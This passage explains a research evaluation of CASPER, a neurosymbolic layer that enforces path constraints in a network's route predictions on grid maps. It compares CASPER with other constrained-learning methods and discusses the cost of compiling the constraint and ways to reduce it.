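On the large maps, all of CASPER's routes were valid, compared with under 7% for the plain network and the approximate methods that finished. But only 12.1% of CASPER's routes were optimal, meaning they had the lowest possible cost, and 40.5% were within 10% of that cost. About 80% of the plain network's few valid routes were optimal. Of the additional valid routes CASPER produced, only about 7% were optimal, compared with about half on the small maps.

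The main limit on the large maps is probably the network's estimate of where the route should go. In a related experiment, the researchers ran an exact search on the same network's probabilities, considering only routes that move right or down. It found the lowest-cost route for 6.3% of maps, no better than CASPER's roughly 7%. They suggest training the network to predict the cost of the terrain instead.

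Other methods already do this and then use a shortest-path program to choose the route. Konathala and colleagues left them out because the program, not the network, makes the final choice. One of these methods, the neurosymbolic diffusion model, predicted 97.4% of the routes correctly on 30×30 maps. It would be the more relevant comparison for a user who needs good routes.

### What the other methods received

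The approximate methods produced few valid routes partly because of how they used the rule. Scallop and DeepSoftLog, two others in the comparison, applied the route rule only in training and then predicted each cell separately. CTSketch also produced its routes without any correction. CASPER did little better when it was used only in training, with just 9.4% of its routes on the large maps valid. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of enforcing a rule during prediction more than any advantage of CASPER over other training methods.

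The failures of the exact methods also depend on the setup. Konathala's group stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example, and under this limit the Semantic Probabilistic Layer failed even on 12×12 maps. Yet Ahmed and colleagues had reported that 78.2% of the layer's routes were identical to the correct one on maps of that size. CASPER scored 73.9% on that measure, although differences between the two studies may account for the gap. A likely reason for the timeout is that Konathala's group described the route as a sequence of timed steps, which gives the circuit many more variables than describing which connections the route uses.

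That description was also necessary for CASPER. In the worst case, the time for its preparation grows in proportion to

$$k^{\,w+1},$$

where $k$ is the largest number of values a variable can have and $w$ is the largest number of earlier variables that the preparation has to consider at once. If each map cell has its own variable, $w$ grows with the width of the map. If each variable instead gives the position at one moment, the next position depends only on the current one and $w$ is 1. But this version allows routes that visit a cell twice, so a program has to remove the loops afterwards.

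Even then, preparing the rule for a 30×30 map took 32 hours and produced a 2.8-gigabyte file. The researchers cut the time to 16 minutes by first removing the cells a route could not occupy at each step: those too far from the start to have been reached, those too far from the goal to finish in time, and those of the wrong checkerboard colour, since every move changes the colour. Limiting routes to the greatest length in the dataset cut the time to nine seconds, but could exclude the best route on a new map.

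The preparation has to run only once for each map size, and the layer is fast afterwards. In both the Sudoku and the route tests, a substantial part of the work was finding a way to write the constraints that the layer could handle, although Konathala and colleagues describe CASPER as needing no problem-specific engineering beyond writing down the constraints.
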